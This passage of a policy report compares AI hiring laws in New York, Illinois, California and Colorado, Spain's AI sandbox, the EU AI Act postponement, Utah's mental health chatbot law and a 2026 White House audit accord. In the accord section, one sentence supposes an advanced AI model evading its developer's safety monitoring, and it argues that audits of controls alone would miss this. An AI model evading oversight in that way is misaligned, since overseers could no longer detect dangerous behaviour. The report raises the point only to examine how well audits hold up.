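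An older Illinois law is closer to New York's audit. Since 2022, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to interview in person have had to report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of the people they accepted and rejected. Illinois was collecting outcomes by group before New York published its first audits. An employer can avoid the reporting duty by having a person look briefly at the results, because it then no longer relies "solely" on the software. The 2024 amendment has no such threshold, but it doesn't extend the reporting duty to other tools.

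California has two sets of rules. The first, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies existing discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require anyone to test for bias, but a court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results.

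Suppose a retailer finds that its screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. In New York it must publish the ratio but doesn't have to act on it. In California it can keep the ratio private, but if a rejected applicant sues, the test and the retailer's response to it are relevant evidence. California's approach gives the retailer a better reason to fix the tool, but it leaves applicants with less information when they are deciding whether to sue.

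The Council published its first draft in March 2022, 16 months before New York began enforcing its law, so the basic approach can't have come from New York's results. The final text appeared after the first studies of those results, and those studies may have influenced details.

California's second set of rules comes from its privacy law, and the part on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that this part applies only to businesses the privacy law already covers, and that its thresholds are very different from Colorado's. The rules require notice before use and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a person. They cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter seriously considers a software score along with other evidence before deciding, the privacy rules don't apply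 to the employer, but the civil rights rules still do.

### Colorado's law before it started

Colorado passed a law on AI decisions in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026. The original act, Senate Bill 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies using such systems also had to assess the systems' impact every year. These assessments were closer to Canada's questionnaire than to New York's audit because a company could do its own, but unlike a Canadian department, it did not have to publish the results.

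The legislature first moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. The National Law Review reports that the court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the order as a temporary restraining order. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May.

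The law replacing Colorado's 2024 AI Act drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also drops the risk management policy and the duty to report risks to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act*. No company had to complete an assessment before the legislature removed the requirement, so the legislature had no evidence of what the assessments would have cost or found. A trial of a few months with volunteer companies could have provided some of that evidence.

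As of December 2026, Colorado companies are preparing for the new act, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. On a plain reading of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the 2024 duties are also repealed on that date, so they would have remained law for the second half of 2026. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) still cited a rulemaking power from the 2024 act as one basis for its proposed rules. Law firms nevertheless treat the 2024 act as never having taken effect, which is right in practice because the attorney general, who alone could enforce it, had joined the request to halt enforcement.

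### Feature by feature

| Feature | New York City | Illinois | California's civil rights rules | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required, but testing can be evidence | Not required |
| Published results | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Software covered | Only if its output is the sole or weightiest factor, or overrules other conclusions | AI used in employment decisions | Software that makes a decision or helps with one | Software whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
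| Notice that the employer uses the software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explanation after a refusal | No | No | No | Within 30 days |
| Review by a person | No | No | No | Where commercially reasonable |
| Vendors | No duties | No specific duties | Can be liable as the employer's agent | Must give customers documentation |
| Enforcement | City agency | State agency, and individuals in court | State agency, and individuals in court | Attorney general only |

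The biggest reversal is in which tools the laws cover. If an employer gives a software score 30% of the weight in a hiring decision, experience 40% and references 30%, New York's law doesn't apply, because experience counts for more than the score. Colorado's almost certainly does, since 30% is more than a minor factor and the score can change who gets the job. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, unless they produce something like a score or ranking that influences the decision.

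Rejected applicants rarely know enough about the tool to complain, which made New York's law difficult to enforce. Colorado also addresses this problem. Employers there will have to explain within 30 days what part the software played in a refusal, and tell the applicant how to find out the software's name, version and developer. The applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the underlying evidence and has the authority to override the decision, but the employer can decline if a review would not be commercially reasonable.

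The employer still decides whether the law covers its software. If it wrongly concludes that the software is only a minor factor, it won't send the applicant an explanation, and the applicant will have no more reason to complain than one in New York. Broader coverage makes that conclusion harder to justify, but the employer has to justify it only if someone asks.

*Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, a commentary by the consumer privacy group EPIC, criticises the act for exempting many industries that are likely to use such software and for not letting individuals sue. The first objection applies less to hiring than to other fields. Insurers and healthcare providers are exempt from much of the act, but the exemptions don't cover how they treat their own job applicants and employees.

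The objection about enforcement is stronger. The act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that it needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, to write the rules and begin enforcing duties across hiring, housing, lending, insurance, education and public benefits. New York's department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and Colorado's will have very little new money to do more than that. The penalties are higher, though, at up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff.

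The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general's department must report how many cases it brought and how many violations companies failed to fix in time. Both requirements expire on 1 January 2030, so there will probably be only two reports. They will be useful, but New York's experience suggests that a low count may not mean companies are complying.

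The details depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments from 11 August to 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw also complained that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. This complaint is fair, although the Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, because Australia's pilot produced at least a rough figure for the time a short assessment takes and Colorado had no equivalent.

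### Explaining the similarities

Neither the Colorado act nor the legislature's summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions New York, but that alone means little because laws rarely name the laws they are based on. The bill went from introduction to the governor's signature in only 13 days, so anyone who weighed evidence from other places probably did so earlier. Colorado House Democrats' *House passes bill to establish Colorado’s regulatory framework on automated decision-making technology* attributes many of the bill's provisions to a task force convened by the governor that met over six months. A March draft, Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), already covered the same subject as the final act and would also have replaced the 2024 provisions entirely.

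Existing law explains much of the design of these later laws. Illinois and California put their rules inside general discrimination law, which already provided an agency, a list of protected groups and remedies, so they did not need an audit to define the offence. Colorado's requirement to explain a refusal has an older precedent in federal law, though it looks like a response to New York's problems. Lenders have long had to tell people why they refused them credit, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The Colorado act accepts a lender's federal notice in place of the one it requires if the federal notice contains the same information.

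Lobbying better explains what Colorado removed between 2024 and 2026. *Colorado Act Legislation*, from the law firm Taft, describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses, in which many technology companies warned that the 2024 act would drive firms out of the state. EPIC also points to pressure from the Trump administration, which opposed state AI laws. But businesses did not get everything they wanted. The final act covers software that is far from decisive, and the Chamber was still trying to narrow that coverage in October.

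Shared advisers probably explain much of the common vocabulary. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored all of Colorado's bills on the subject, belonged to a working group of legislators from many states that the Future of Privacy Forum helped run. The Forum had also commented on New York's draft rules. Colorado's 2024 act closely resembled a Connecticut bill by another member of the group. Both divided duties between "developers" and "deployers" and focused on "consequential decisions". The group could easily have passed on lessons from New York without leaving a record.

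It is unclear whether the three states dropped the audit because New York's audits had revealed so little. The timing of Colorado's 2026 act fits that explanation, but businesses also had good reason to oppose a yearly audit because of its cost alone. The broader coverage is slightly better evidence that the states learned from New York, because companies had no reason to ask for it. But Colorado's 2024 act already covered software that merely assisted a decision, and its drafting had begun before anyone had much evidence from New York.

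### Spain's sandbox and the European duty

Spain had a more direct route to influence, since it designed its sandbox to try out the EU's AI Act. The government created the sandbox in November 2023 through Royal Decree 817/2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. In April 2025 it announced the 12 participating high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, biometrics, essential services and critical infrastructure. The companies applied the Act's requirements to their own products, with advice from officials and outside experts, but received no exemption from existing law.

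In December 2025 Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published 16 guides that came out of the sandbox. Most cover a single duty, such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping or technical documentation, and the others include a general introduction, examples and a set of checklists. A company making recruitment software can use them to work out what its documentation should contain before an inspection.

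The Spanish guides are not binding. Regulators will have to presume that a company meets a requirement if it follows the official European standard covering that requirement. A company that follows a Spanish guide gets no such presumption, and a regulator in another country may read the requirement differently.

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other countries. When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority gives it a report that it can use as evidence when it seeks approval. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. This protection is firmer than what Britain's data protection regulator offers in its sandbox.

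The EU made sandboxes mandatory in 2024, before Spain had chosen the participants for its pilot, so the duty to run them did not come from the pilot's results. The Commission had already included optional sandboxes in its 2021 proposal, before Spain announced the pilot. Spain may still have influenced the negotiations politically by arguing for the idea, particularly as it chaired the talks among governments in the second half of 2023.

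### The European postponement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year. According to the law firm CMS, the amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level.

| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
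| Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are a small improvement. Under the original dates, a country could have opened its sandbox on the same day that most high-risk duties began. The current dates leave at least four months between the two, which is still short given that the AI Airlock's experts thought testing alone needed at least six months.

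The main official reason for the postponement was a lack of standards. Europe's standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies would use to meet the high-risk requirements, and many governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce those requirements. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the two later dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the amendment from a larger package and hurried it through so that it would take effect before 2 August.

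The Commission's first version of the amendment tied the start date to the standards, which is good evidence that missing standards mattered. But they were not the only problem, because the amendment also changes the Act's scope and simplifies it, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* lists. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes reducing the regulatory burden as one of the amendment's aims.

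Industry had asked for that. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the industry association ACT, says that ACT had told policymakers the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and that the amendment addressed several of its members' concerns. A lobby group has a reason to exaggerate its success, but industry pressure seems to explain the simplification measures better than the late standards do.

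Pilot evidence seems to have mattered much less. AESIA published its guides the month after the Commission proposed the delay, although Spanish officials may have shared what they were learning before then. The guides are also an argument against postponement, since they show that a regulator can turn the Act's requirements into practical instructions without waiting for standards. A company could reasonably reply that it does not want to redesign its product around a Spanish guide and then again for the European standard. If the standards are late again, companies may still have to comply without them, because the EU chose fixed dates.

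### Utah's mental health chatbots

Utah is the clearest American example of a government studying a use of AI and then legislating on it. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with a "learning laboratory", which picks a subject, consults experts and recommends legislation. The office can also sign an agreement that temporarily reduces a company's penalties, or gives it time to correct a breach, while it tests a product. The office chose mental health as its first subject and signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a chatbot for teenagers.

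The legislature passed House Bill 452 in early 2025, and the law took effect that May. A company offering a mental health chatbot must make clear that the user is talking to AI, and generally may not sell users' health information or what they type. It must label any advertisements it shows and may not target them based on users' conversations. The law also gives a company a defence against claims that its chatbot practises therapy without a licence. To qualify, the company must write a policy on matters such as testing and the involvement of licensed therapists, follow it and file it with the state.

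The office's work led fairly directly to these provisions, which deal with the problems it had been studying. But the law drew more on consultation and research than on measured trial results. The office opened in July 2024 and the governor signed the bill in March 2025, so no agreement lasting the full 12 months could have ended by then. The legislature therefore had no long-term evidence on whether reminding distressed teenagers that a chatbot is not human changes how they use it. Utah legislated quickly partly because its office had a narrow subject and a duty to advise the legislature, neither of which New York's 2018 task force on the city's algorithms had.

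### Auditors for the largest AI companies

The newest American audit commitment covers the most advanced AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

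The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before the company has written the standards the auditor will use to judge those controls.

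It is not entirely clear what the audit covers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, while Mascellino says they assess the controls. An auditor who assessed only the controls could confirm that a company monitors its model for dangerous behaviour and sends alerts to the right people, without testing whether the model can evade the monitoring. Singapore's pilot required tests of the application itself and did not count checks of procedures.

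Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance (testing, auditing and certification) and would benefit from stricter requirements, but New York's experience supports the argument. The city had rules on auditors' independence, and state auditors still found potential violations.

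The accord's terms have no traceable link to New York's audits or Singapore's pilot. The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures, which leaves little room for methods or precedents. Its structure looks much more like the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. But financial auditors also have professional standards and a regulator, and the accord provides neither.

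Illinois, which left a yearly audit out of its hiring law, may have adopted one for AI safety. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the state's governor has signed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that requires yearly audits by independent third parties. The report should be read with some caution, because it also describes New York State's RAISE Act, which concerns the developers of the most advanced models, as a law about chatbots.
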